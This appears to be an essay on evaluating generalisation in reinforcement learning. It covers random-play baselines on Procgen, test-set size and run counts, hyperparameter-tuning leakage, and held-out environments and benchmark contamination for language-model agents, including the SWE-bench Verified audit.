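Keshari argues that every gap needs a *random floor*, the return of a policy that picks each action with equal probability. Measuring it takes minutes, and the experimenter should do so on both sets of levels, with the same software and draws of levels used for the trained policy.

Keshari tested how much the floor matters by training PPO agents on eight Procgen games, with the usual 200 training levels but for only 8 million steps. Each game had six training runs, three with the IMPALA network and three with a variant that combines image features at several scales. Each trained policy played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on a fixed set of 100 held-out levels.

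Keshari tested each policy under two *action rules*. A PPO policy assigns a probability to each of Procgen's 15 actions. The *sampled* rule draws an action according to those probabilities, as the agent did in training. The *greedy* rule always takes the most probable action. The table gives mean returns over the six runs.

| Game | Random, held-out | Sampled, held-out | Greedy, held-out | Gap, sampled | Gap, greedy |
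|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

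With sampled actions, Miner and Heist have almost the same gap. But on new levels, the Miner policies score five times as high as random play, while the Heist policies are indistinguishable from it. Heist gives a reward of either 0 or 10 per level, so the trained policies finished about 29% of the held-out levels and random play about 32%.

The training levels can also be easier than the held-out ones. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out levels, so a policy that had learned nothing would show a gap of 0.39. That difference is within the margin of error, but the only way to check whether one set is easier is to measure random play on both.

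Random play is a weak baseline. Keshari points out that the best constant action, or a policy trained without seeing the screen, would be a stricter one. In CoinRun, the policies solved 57% of new levels with almost no gap. Random play solves 33%, but a policy trained on blank observations collects half the maximum return, so the 57% is less impressive than the comparison with random play suggests.

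Keshari then trained agents for 25 million steps on three of the games, using 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16. These runs therefore differ from the earlier ones in more than training length. The returns are for actions sampled from the policy.

| Game | Training return, 8M → 25M | Held-out return, 8M → 25M | Gap, 8M → 25M |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.12 → 29.98 | 18.35 → 27.87 | −0.23 → 2.11 |
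| FruitBot | 24.10 → 26.88 | 22.89 → 20.96 | 1.22 → 5.92 |
| Heist | 4.42 → 6.94 | 2.88 → 3.00 | 1.54 → 3.94 |

The gap grew in all three games, but performance on new levels changed differently in each. The policies got much better at new levels in StarPilot and somewhat worse in FruitBot. In Heist they stayed at the level of random play while their training return rose to twice the floor. Someone who saw only the gaps would conclude that longer training had hurt generalisation in every game. A gap from one environment is also a poor guide to the gap in another, since the same algorithm's gap changed sign within a single game when the training set-up changed.

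### Sampled or greedy actions

In all six Miner runs, the policies scored above random play with sampled actions and below it with greedy actions, using the same networks and levels. In FruitBot, greedy actions scored higher in every run, so no single correction factor converts one kind of score into the other.

A greedy policy can do worse than chance if it gets stuck. When no action is much more probable than the rest, the greedy rule still picks the one narrowly ahead, and may repeat a useless move for the whole episode where random play would eventually get unstuck. Another explanation Keshari considered is that several of Procgen's 15 actions have identical effects in a given game. A policy that puts most of its probability on moving left may split it over three actions, and the greedy rule may then choose a different move that is less probable overall but isn't split. Adding up the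 probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing didn't raise the scores in Miner or Heist, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't prove the first one.

Actions that do the same thing also make a policy's *entropy* harder to interpret. Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions, and researchers often use it to judge whether the policy has settled on a way of playing. By the cut-offs Keshari chose, six of the eight games had suspiciously high entropy. But between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from spreading probability over equivalent actions, and four of those six policies clearly beat random play on new levels. Comparing the return with the floor is the more direct check.

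Most researchers don't deliberately choose an action rule. Of the eleven published Procgen projects in Keshari's audit that test on held-out levels, all sample their PPO-style agents' actions, nine of them only because it is the code's default. Sampling is a sensible default, since it tests the policy that was trained. But a reader who reruns the code with greedy actions may get very different numbers without knowing why. Keshari doesn't claim that any published score is wrong.

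The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the agents trained for 8 million steps were weak, with a mean held-out score of 0.19 on Procgen's scale from 0 to 1. Keshari also settled on the statistical plan only after seeing a first round of results. These limits don't affect the main observation that one set of networks can score above or below chance depending on a setting that papers seldom mention.

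### How many test levels

Procgen's code draws the test levels at random each time unless the experimenter fixes the draw, so testing the same policy twice gives two different scores. Keshari compared the two networks on Heist after 25 million steps, using three separate draws. For the difference in held-out return, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the networks were equally good) ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. By the usual 0.05 threshold, a researcher could have reported either a better network or no significant difference, depending on the draw. Both networks scored close to random play.

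The remedy is to fix the draw and use more levels. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a number of levels that is enough in the worst case. Take one policy, fixed before the draw, whose return on any level lies between 0 and 1. Test it for one episode on each of *n* levels drawn independently from the generator. With a probability of at least 95%, the measured mean is within

√( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

of the policy's true mean over all levels.

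| Test levels | Margin of error, at most |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 |
| 200 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 |

With 200 levels, a policy that scores 0.70 could have a true average score anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. Halving the margin takes four times as many levels. The bound is conservative because it holds however the returns vary. For a policy that solves 95% of levels, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 0.03 with 200 levels.

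*Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) averages Procgen returns over 100 evaluation episodes. By this bound, the average for one policy in one game is accurate only to within 0.136. An average over 16 games, with 100 episodes in each, would be accurate to within about 0.034. A small test can therefore be adequate for a claim about the whole suite even when its estimates for individual games are very imprecise.

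Playing more episodes on the same levels can't replace testing on more levels. Keshari's 384 episodes all took place on the same 100 held-out levels, so they measure performance on those levels fairly well, but if the levels happen to be unusually hard, more episodes won't correct for it. With a generator, there is no need to limit the number of test levels, since testing a finished policy on 10,000 levels takes far less time than training it.

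### How many training runs

Hoeffding's inequality applies to one fixed policy, but most papers make claims about an algorithm. The same algorithm produces a different policy each time it is trained, because the starting weights and the agent's exploration are random. Testing one policy on a million levels would establish its return almost exactly, but would not show how the next training run will turn out.

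Suppose the true returns of an algorithm's policies vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a policy's return varies between levels with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1. With *K* runs, each tested on its own *n* levels, the standard error of the overall mean is

√( 0.10²/K + 0.5²/(K·n) ).

Three runs with 200 levels each give a standard error of 0.061. Raising the number of levels to 10,000 per run only lowers it to 0.058, while ten runs with 200 levels each lower it to 0.034. Past a few hundred levels, adding runs reduces the standard error much more than adding levels.

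Unfortunately, runs take a lot of computing time. Ten runs of all 16 Procgen games in the easy setting take about 20 days on one graphics processor. Cobbe and colleagues based Procgen's original results on three runs.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how misleading results from a few runs can be. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 Atari games with two to three hours of play per game. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs. They drew small groups from the 100 runs to simulate what such papers would have reported.

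The medians over games, which these papers used to rank algorithms, varied a great deal from one group of runs to another, and some published medians were far too high or too low. For one pair of algorithms, the published order was probably wrong. Medians were also biased. For SPR, using five runs instead of 100 changed the expected median by 0.03, while its improvement over a rival was 0.08. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison of medians needs 50 to 100 runs, which is more than most researchers can run.

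They therefore recommend statistics that make better use of a few runs. The *interquartile mean* pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. With 16 games and five runs of each, it averages the middle 40 of the 80 scores. Very high scores on one game can't dominate it, as they can an ordinary mean, and it varies less than a median does.

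Agarwal and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a *stratified bootstrap*. For each game, the researcher draws five scores at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and then calculates the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This captures the variation between training runs that Hoeffding's inequality leaves out. With only three runs, however, the intervals are too narrow, as Agarwal and colleagues found when they checked them against 200 real runs.

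*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reached a similar conclusion on a much simpler task. With ten runs of DQN, several standard kinds of confidence interval missed the true mean. About 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals, and about 30 gave a good estimate of the mean.

The interquartile mean can hide failures in some games, which is a drawback for anyone studying generalisation. If an agent fails completely in four of the 16 games, those failures make up 20 of its 80 scores, exactly the bottom quarter that the calculation discards. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores, which would reveal such failures. A table of held-out returns by game, with the random floor beside each, would show which games the agent failed.

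### How tuning leaks the test

So far we have assumed that the policy is fixed before the test. In practice, a researcher tries many settings of the *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, and saves many *checkpoints*, which are copies of the network at different stages of training. Choosing among these by their scores on the test levels inflates the winning score, just as submitting repeatedly to a secret test does.

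Hoeffding's inequality can be extended to cover several candidates at once, as long as they are all fixed in advance. For 50 candidates, the margin grows from 0.096 to 0.138 with 200 test levels, and from 0.014 to 0.019 with 10,000. A large test set therefore keeps the margin small even with 50 candidates. But researchers usually choose each new setting after seeing how the last one did, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

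Some Atari papers report the highest score an agent reached at any point in training, while others report its score at the end. CURL's published results used the highest score, and they put it ahead of an earlier algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out far above CURL's published results, so DER was very probably the better of the two under equal conditions.

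Tuning can overfit even when the environment never changes. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) used several automatic methods to search for good PPO settings on Acrobot, a classic task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Each method scored settings by training agents with one or more fixed random seeds, which determine such things as the starting weights. Eimer et al. then trained agents with the selected settings on new seeds. The table gives results for random search and for DEHB, which tries many settings briefly and continues with the promising ones. The numbers are returns with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

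| Random seeds used in tuning | DEHB: in tuning → in test | Random search: in tuning → in test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 → 341 | 78 → 137 |
| 3 | 76 → 381 | 88 → 99 |
| 5 | 79 → 465 | 89 → 117 |
| 10 | 156 → 465 | 108 → 100 |

The tuning method DEHB chose settings that scored best by its own measure but were among the worst on the test. Using more random seeds in tuning helped random search at first but didn't fix this problem for DEHB. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many runs makes the search harder. The results vary widely between repetitions, so the exact ratios are uncertain. On BigFish, a Procgen game, another tuning method produced settings that did about five times worse on new random seeds.

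The effect also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) showed it in a program for solving logic problems that was tuned on a single problem with a single random seed. To guard against it, *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses separate random seeds for its 200 tuning trials and its evaluation.

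Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons. A new method gets an unfair advantage if its score comes from the runs used to tune it while the older method's score comes from fresh runs, or if it has a larger tuning budget. Eimer and colleagues note that tuning for IDAAC, a leading Procgen algorithm, used 810 training runs. They ask researchers to give every method in a comparison the same tuning budget and range of settings to search, and to publish the budget, the range and the random seeds for tuning and testing.

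### Validation levels

Supervised learning solves the problem with a third set of examples, and a level generator makes this easy to copy. The researcher compares settings and checkpoints on *validation levels*, which the agent never trains on, and uses the test levels only for the final measurement. In Procgen this could work as follows:

1. Reserve levels 0 to 199 for training, 10,000 others for validation and another 10,000 for the test.
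2. Train several agents with each candidate setting, and pick the setting with the highest mean return on the validation levels.
3. Train new agents with that setting from new random seeds. If they are likely to overfit late in training, use the validation levels to pick a checkpoint from each run.
4. Test every one of these agents once on the test levels, and report all the results.

Step 3 needs new agents because of what happened in Acrobot. The runs that scored best in the tuning stage may have been lucky, and fresh levels alone wouldn't reveal that.

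Choosing settings by training return would avoid the leak too, but it wouldn't favour settings that generalise over settings that memorise.

If a designer uses 10,000 validation levels to choose the settings of an algorithm trained on 200 levels, the result depends on information that someone with only 200 levels wouldn't have. This weakens a claim that the algorithm generalises well from 200 levels. The strict alternative is to train on 160 of the 200 and validate on the other 40. But by Hoeffding's inequality, 40 levels can only measure a policy's return to within 0.21, which is too coarse to separate most settings. For comparing algorithms, the larger validation set seems better, provided that every algorithm gets it and the paper reports its use.

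When the test levels differ from the training levels by design, the validation levels should come from the training generator, or differ from it in some way other than the change being tested. Suppose the test is whether CoinRun agents can find a coin that has moved. If the validation levels also have moved coins, the researcher will pick settings that work for moved coins, and the test will no longer measure how well the algorithm handles a change it wasn't tuned for.

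### Separate games for tuning

Testing on new levels of a game doesn't stop a designer from tuning an algorithm to that game. To address this, Castro of Google DeepMind, in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (October 2025), asks researchers to state two sets of environments: M_train, on which they tune the algorithm, and M_eval, on which they evaluate it. Ideally, the two sets should not overlap, and researchers should compare algorithms only on M_eval.

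For Atari, this would revive the original practice of tuning on a separate set of games, which Castro says has become less common. Like that practice, it doesn't guard against memorisation, so it complements held-out levels but doesn't replace them.

How well tuning on a subset of environments works depends on how many the researcher uses. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that tuned algorithms on two of six environments and then compared them on all six. The conclusions varied widely depending on which two were used, and varied even more when only three training runs were used to pick the settings. The conclusions were noticeably more stable with three tuning environments.

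Papers also need to state whether each held-out set is for validation or testing. *Vintix II* (2026) had to devise its own split of the 12 environments in the ControlGym suite, and it describes the three it held out both as validation environments and as a test set. Readers can't tell from those labels alone whether anyone used the three to make choices.

Castro also recommends reporting other details that affect scores. Agents usually learn with a *discount factor*, which makes later rewards count for less, but researchers score them without one, so he wants papers to state the discount used in both training and scoring. He also wants researchers to state and justify the length of training, and to explain how their software turns a game into a formal decision problem. For example, losing a life ends the episode by default in two popular code libraries but not in two others, and this alone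 can greatly change the results.

He also advises researchers to rely less on averages over many games, including the interquartile mean, which he and Agarwal had recommended four years earlier. When he compared DQN with its successor Rainbow, the ranking depended heavily on which subset of Atari games he used. He would rather researchers reported results game by game, and used a benchmark whose games are varied, familiar to readers and made by people with no stake in the research.

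A Procgen study could hold out both games and levels. The researchers would tune on a few games using validation levels, fix the settings, and train new agents on the remaining games. They would then report each agent's return on test levels alongside the return of a random policy. Repeating this with different tuning games would show how much the ranking depends on which games were used for tuning.

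## Held-out environments for language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far started from random weights, so everything they learned came from their training levels. A language-model agent starts from a network that has already learned, in *pre-training*, to predict the next piece of text across much of the public internet. Developers often train it further on demonstrations, and then by reinforcement learning. The language model is the policy. It observes text, such as a web page or a description of a room, and its action is the text it writes in reply.

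Pre-training makes a clean train-test split harder to achieve for language-model agents. A test problem held out of reinforcement learning may still have appeared, with its answer, in the pre-training data. The model can also do many tasks before reinforcement learning begins, so a good score in a new environment doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught it anything that carries over. The baseline therefore has to be the same model before reinforcement learning, because random play is far too weak a comparison.

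### Four things to hold out

Experimenters have held out four kinds of thing from language models:

- *Task instances.* Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, generated 1,000 arithmetic expressions of five steps each, trained on 700 and kept back 300. This is the equivalent of holding out Procgen levels.
- *Task types.* Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, wrote over 100 generators of problems that a program can check. They trained a model on several kinds of algebra problem and tested it on a kind it had not practised.
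- *Whole environments.* Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in a simulated online shop and tested them in a simulated household, which has different observations and different commands.
- *Whole domains.* Stojanovski and colleagues also trained a model only on algorithmic problems and tested it on geometry.

Researchers don't use these words consistently. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls any test in a new environment "cross-domain". The order of the list also doesn't reliably predict difficulty. In Reasoning Gym, training on algorithmic problems raised accuracy on a held-out algorithmic task by 7.4 percentage points and accuracy on algebra by 29.1. The two tests used different problems, so the comparison is rough. Still, people choose how to label domains, and two domains with different labels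 may need much the same skills.

### Training in one environment, testing in four others

Xi and colleagues' study, from March 2026, is the most direct test of holding out whole environments. They used two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters, and five text environments:

- WebShop, an online shop in which the agent has to find a product that matches a request;
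- SearchQA, in which it answers questions with the help of a search engine;
- TextCraft, in which it crafts items from Minecraft;
- ALFWorld, in which it does household tasks;
- BabyAI, the grid worlds with written instructions.

Each model was trained in one environment at a time, then tested in all five, with eight attempts at every task. The table gives the change in score from the starting model, on a scale of 0 to 100.

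| Trained in | 3B: same environment | 3B: other four | 7B: same environment | 7B: other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.56 | +6.29 | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.13 | +4.69 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +59.38 | −0.66 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +78.62 | +4.91 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +24.72 | +1.40 | +21.79 | −3.23 |

On average, the 3B model gained about 51 points and the 7B model about 41 in the training environment, but both gained only a little over 3 points in other environments. Skills carried over easily between tasks within an environment. When the 7B model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. An experimenter who held out only tasks would have concluded that the training generalised very well.

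Individual results varied widely around the averages over four environments. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment, and fell in the other 12. Training the 7B model on SearchQA raised its WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07 but lowered its ALFWorld score from 26.56 to 16.75. The WebShop gain is probably due to both SearchQA and WebShop rewarding good search queries.

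The worst case was training on BabyAI, which cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, but WebShop doesn't. Xi and colleagues examined the agent's attempts and think it came to depend on the list, then failed to produce valid actions without one.

That explanation is plausible, but the 3B model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The 7B model's drop doesn't look like an accident of one training run, because another 7B agent, first trained in TextCraft, fell from 38.30 to 23.0 in WebShop after further training in BabyAI. Perhaps the larger model had more skill to lose. A direct test of the explanation would be to train the 7B model in a version of BabyAI without the list and see whether the drop disappears.

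Xi and colleagues also trained agents in several environments in turn. A 7B agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly more than the 80.88 it got from training in TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. Training in all five environments, one after another, worked about as well as mixing them. This is encouraging for training one agent to handle five known environments, but it doesn't measure how the agent would perform in a new one, because the experimenters held none out.

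### Which training environments preserve other skills

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied what developers should train an agent on when they don't know where it will be used. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck). They trained the model in one environment, tested it in the others, and averaged the results over three training runs.

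The plain model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had little skill there that training could damage. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting policies. They trained the first briefly with reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the second on expert demonstrations in SciWorld and the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives the second policy's success rates in per cent.

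| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting policy) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |

All twelve held-out scores are below the starting policy's. The agent solved 18.0% of SciWorld's tasks before training, 13.0% after training in Sokoban and 10.0% after training in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues describe Sokoban as giving "stronger generalization" in SciWorld than the more realistic ALFWorld does, which is true only in the sense that training in Sokoban lowered the score less. The smaller drop is still surprising, since ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving objects around rooms with typed commands, while Sokoban is an abstract grid.

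They suggest that two properties of a training environment help preserve skills elsewhere. *State information richness* is the amount of material the agent has to read at each step, which they measure in characters. They measure *planning complexity* by the average number of steps the starting policy takes, counting every failure as 50 steps. Sokoban is high on both (3,114 characters and 44.0 steps). ALFWorld has much shorter observations (1,572 characters), and WebShop needs fewer steps (33.9).

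With four environments and two properties, many other explanations would fit as well. ALFWorld's 42.0 steps are hardly different from SciWorld's 43.5, and since failures count as 50, the measure partly reflects how often the starting policy fails. Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". They did rule out one simple alternative, that training in Sokoban did less harm only because the agent learned less there. After twice as much training, the Sokoban agent had gained about as much as agents trained in ALFWorld, or more, and still kept more of its other skills than agents trained in ALFWorld or WebShop.

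The number of characters in an observation is easy to change, so Liu and colleagues added a little irrelevant text to the agent's observations in half of the training episodes. In ALFWorld, for example, the text might mention that the wall is blue or describe a monitor showing a WebShop page. The task, actions and rewards stayed the same. With the second starting policy, the added text raised the total of the held-out success rates by 7% after training in ALFWorld, 33% after WebShop and 6% after Sokoban. For the first policy, they report gains of 33% to 43%, but their formula gives only 20% to 30% when applied to the success rates they print, which leave out SciWorld.

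They recommend starting with a small amount of such text and increasing it until performance in the training environment starts to suffer. They also recommend letting the agent reason step by step during training. The method requires few resources and seems worth trying, but it mostly just reduces the harm that training does to held-out performance. In 14 of the 15 held-out tests, the agent trained with extra text still did worse than the policy it had started from.

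Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains in new environments, while Liu and colleagues mostly found losses, even for the same pair of training and test environments. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' 7B model by 5.7 points, but lowered the WebShop success rates of Liu and colleagues' two policies by 19.2 and 7.8 points. The models and their training histories differ. Both of Liu and colleagues' policies had already been trained in WebShop, so they could forget what they had learned there.

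Because of that history, Sokoban was the only environment held out from the second policy at every stage after pre-training. Liu and colleagues used this to measure how earlier training changes the outcome. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, the first policy lost 58% of its ALFWorld success rate, while the second, which had already been trained in ALFWorld, lost 22%. In Sokoban, where neither had been trained, the first policy gained 2% and the second lost 36%. A score in a held-out environment can therefore depend heavily on training done before the experiment.

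### When the model has already met the test

*Contamination* means that test material got into the training data. It can spoil a train-test split even when the experimenter keeps all the test problems out of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of test problems by reasoning, but memorised the answers to a random half of them during pre-training. It gets that half right and 40% of the rest, so it scores 70%. The generalisation gap may still be close to zero, because the model also did well on its training problems.

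Wu and colleagues found strong evidence of this in mathematics. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models could complete the rest exactly. The table shows the percentage of problems that two models completed.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
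| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nobody can guess the exact wording of half the problems in MATH-500, so the Qwen model must have met them. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these truncated problems, and Llama to 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen model, its ability to complete the wording disappeared. (A score of zero on this test is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model may have learned the solution to a problem without being able to recite it.)

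Several research groups reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little for Llama models or made them worse. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for this. Qwen might be so good at mathematics that almost any training brings out its ability, or the training might help it retrieve answers it had memorised.

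To tell these apart, they wrote a generator called RandomCalculation, which builds arithmetic expressions from numbers between 0 and 100, along with their fractions, squares and cubes. On these problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when the rewards were correct, eventually beating the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the model made at most marginal gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. When they reversed the rewards so that wrong answers earned more, performance collapsed.

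They also explain how random rewards could help. The learning algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. To keep the changes small, it limits how far one update can move the probability of a word, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. If the old probability is 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, which restrain random rises and falls equally. But if it is 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies. As a result, words that were already likely, such as those in a memorised answer, become more likely on average.

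This mechanism would strengthen any answer the model was confident about, including one it had worked out rather than memorised, so it doesn't establish memorisation by itself. The comparison between MATH-500 and RandomCalculation is also imperfect, because long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics and was scored differently, with partial credit for near misses. Training also started from a prompt format that made the model do badly, so much of the gain on MATH-500 came from recovering what it could already do without that format, not from memory. A better test would train the model with random rewards and then measure it on competition problems written after its release. Even so, the exact completions leave little doubt that a Qwen2.5 score on MATH-500 can't serve as a held-out score.

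### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination also affected SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of programming agents. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 public Python projects, and OpenAI released it in 2024 after experts had screened the problems in the original SWE-bench. The agent gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the fault is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports the results of an audit and explains why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

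For the part of the audit that covered the tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't reliably solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them, which is 59.4% of the problems reviewed and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair fails if it gives that function another name. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

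OpenAI also tested whether models had memorized the problems. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some of the problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini recited details of both the fix and the description.

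These two faults make each other worse. A flawed test rejects a solution worked out from the problem's description but accepts the official fix recalled from memory, so a higher score on such problems is evidence of better recall. OpenAI found that one problem requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for, and that its own model, GPT-5.2, recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it.

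OpenAI doesn't estimate how many of the 500 problems each model had seen or how much this raised its score, so the audit can't be used to correct old scores. But it is good evidence that high scores on the benchmark no longer separate skill from exposure. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now also labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro in the meantime, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It also advises people who publish benchmarks to protect them with passwords or *canary strings*, unique pieces of text that let developers find a file and remove it from their training data. In the longer run it wants privately written tests, which have the drawbacks of secrecy that ARC-AGI-3 illustrates.

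### Fresh problems from a generator

A problem generator can restore the train-test split without secrecy. The experimenter can generate new problems after the model's training has ended, so the training data could contain them only by coincidence. Such coincidences are unlikely because there are so many possible problems. A five-step expression in RandomCalculation contains six numbers and five operations. With 101 whole numbers and four operations to choose from, there are 101⁶ × 4⁵, or about 10¹⁵, possibilities, before counting fractions, powers or brackets. The training data certainly covered the rules of arithmetic, but the test is supposed to measure whether the model can apply them to new numbers.

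A generator needs a reliable checker to work as both a test and a training environment. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) defines such an environment as a text template, a program that fills it in, and a program that scores the answer. Checking an answer is often much easier than solving the problem. For example, the generator can pick a function *f*, give the model its derivative *f′* to integrate, and compare the answer with *f*, without having to integrate anything itself. Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 of these environments by hand.

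Fresh problems don't remove every kind of overfitting. Both Reasoning Gym and Zeng and colleagues' collection are public, so a developer can train on a generator for as long as they like. Testing on new problems from that generator is then a same-distribution test, with the same blind spots as testing on new CoinRun levels. Stojanovski and colleagues say that generating problems "eliminates memorization concerns". That is right for individual problems, but too strong overall, because a model can still learn habits that suit the generator.

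Changing a generator's difficulty setting exposes some of these habits. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved from easy to hard settings, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 71.9 percentage points on code problems and 33.8 on graph problems. They take this as a sign that current models may be applying templates, but the drops may also come from the extra difficulty, a common problem with shifted tests.

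Holding out whole generators is a stricter test, and the gains on it were mixed. On held-out tasks within a category, accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra but by only 2.0 in cognition and 3.3 in games. With three runs on 50 problems, 2 points is about three answers out of 150. Across categories, geometry accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.2% after training on algorithmic tasks, while two kinds of training slightly lowered accuracy on ARC-style puzzles. Some of the larger gains may come from learning to present answers in the format the checker requires, which would help in every category. Comparison with a model rewarded only for format would measure this effect.

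Stojanovski and colleagues also tested their models on outside benchmarks, where contamination makes the results hard to interpret. After training on generated mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 45.1% to 46.2%. Other groups also saw a big gain for Qwen and almost none for Llama when they trained with random rewards. Wu and colleagues didn't examine this particular Qwen model, and the training may have taught it something, but its improvement on MATH is poor evidence of that.

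The method also covers only problems that a program can mark. Zeng and colleagues point out that programs can't check creative writing or in-depth research in this way, and that the difficulty of such tasks is hard to control. Writing good generators takes expert labour. When they asked leading language models to write them, the generators tended to have ambiguous questions, invalid or repetitive problems, or checkers that could fail on diverse answers. Generated problems may also be unlike the work people want done. In an interview with Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, Ross Taylor argued that people are mostly building the wrong environments, "like puzzles, games etc", when they should start from the new abilities they want a model to acquire.

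### Can broad training replace a strict split?

Some people would address overfitting by adding more training environments. In a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that if excelling at programming contests doesn't give a model good judgement about a real codebase, one response is to "expand the suite of environments". With enough expansion, a strict train-test split seems less important, because a model trained in thousands of varied environments will rarely meet a task unlike all of them. Similarly, an agent trained on unlimited CoinRun levels has hardly any gap between its training and test performance.

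Zeng and colleagues provide the best evidence for the premise, which they call "environment scaling". They set aside 50 of their 400 environments at random and trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and everything else was kept the same. Accuracy in the 50 held-out environments rose with every increase, for all four models. A single environment can produce unlimited problems, so more data alone would not explain the gains. The CoinRun experiments found the same pattern when they increased the number of training levels.

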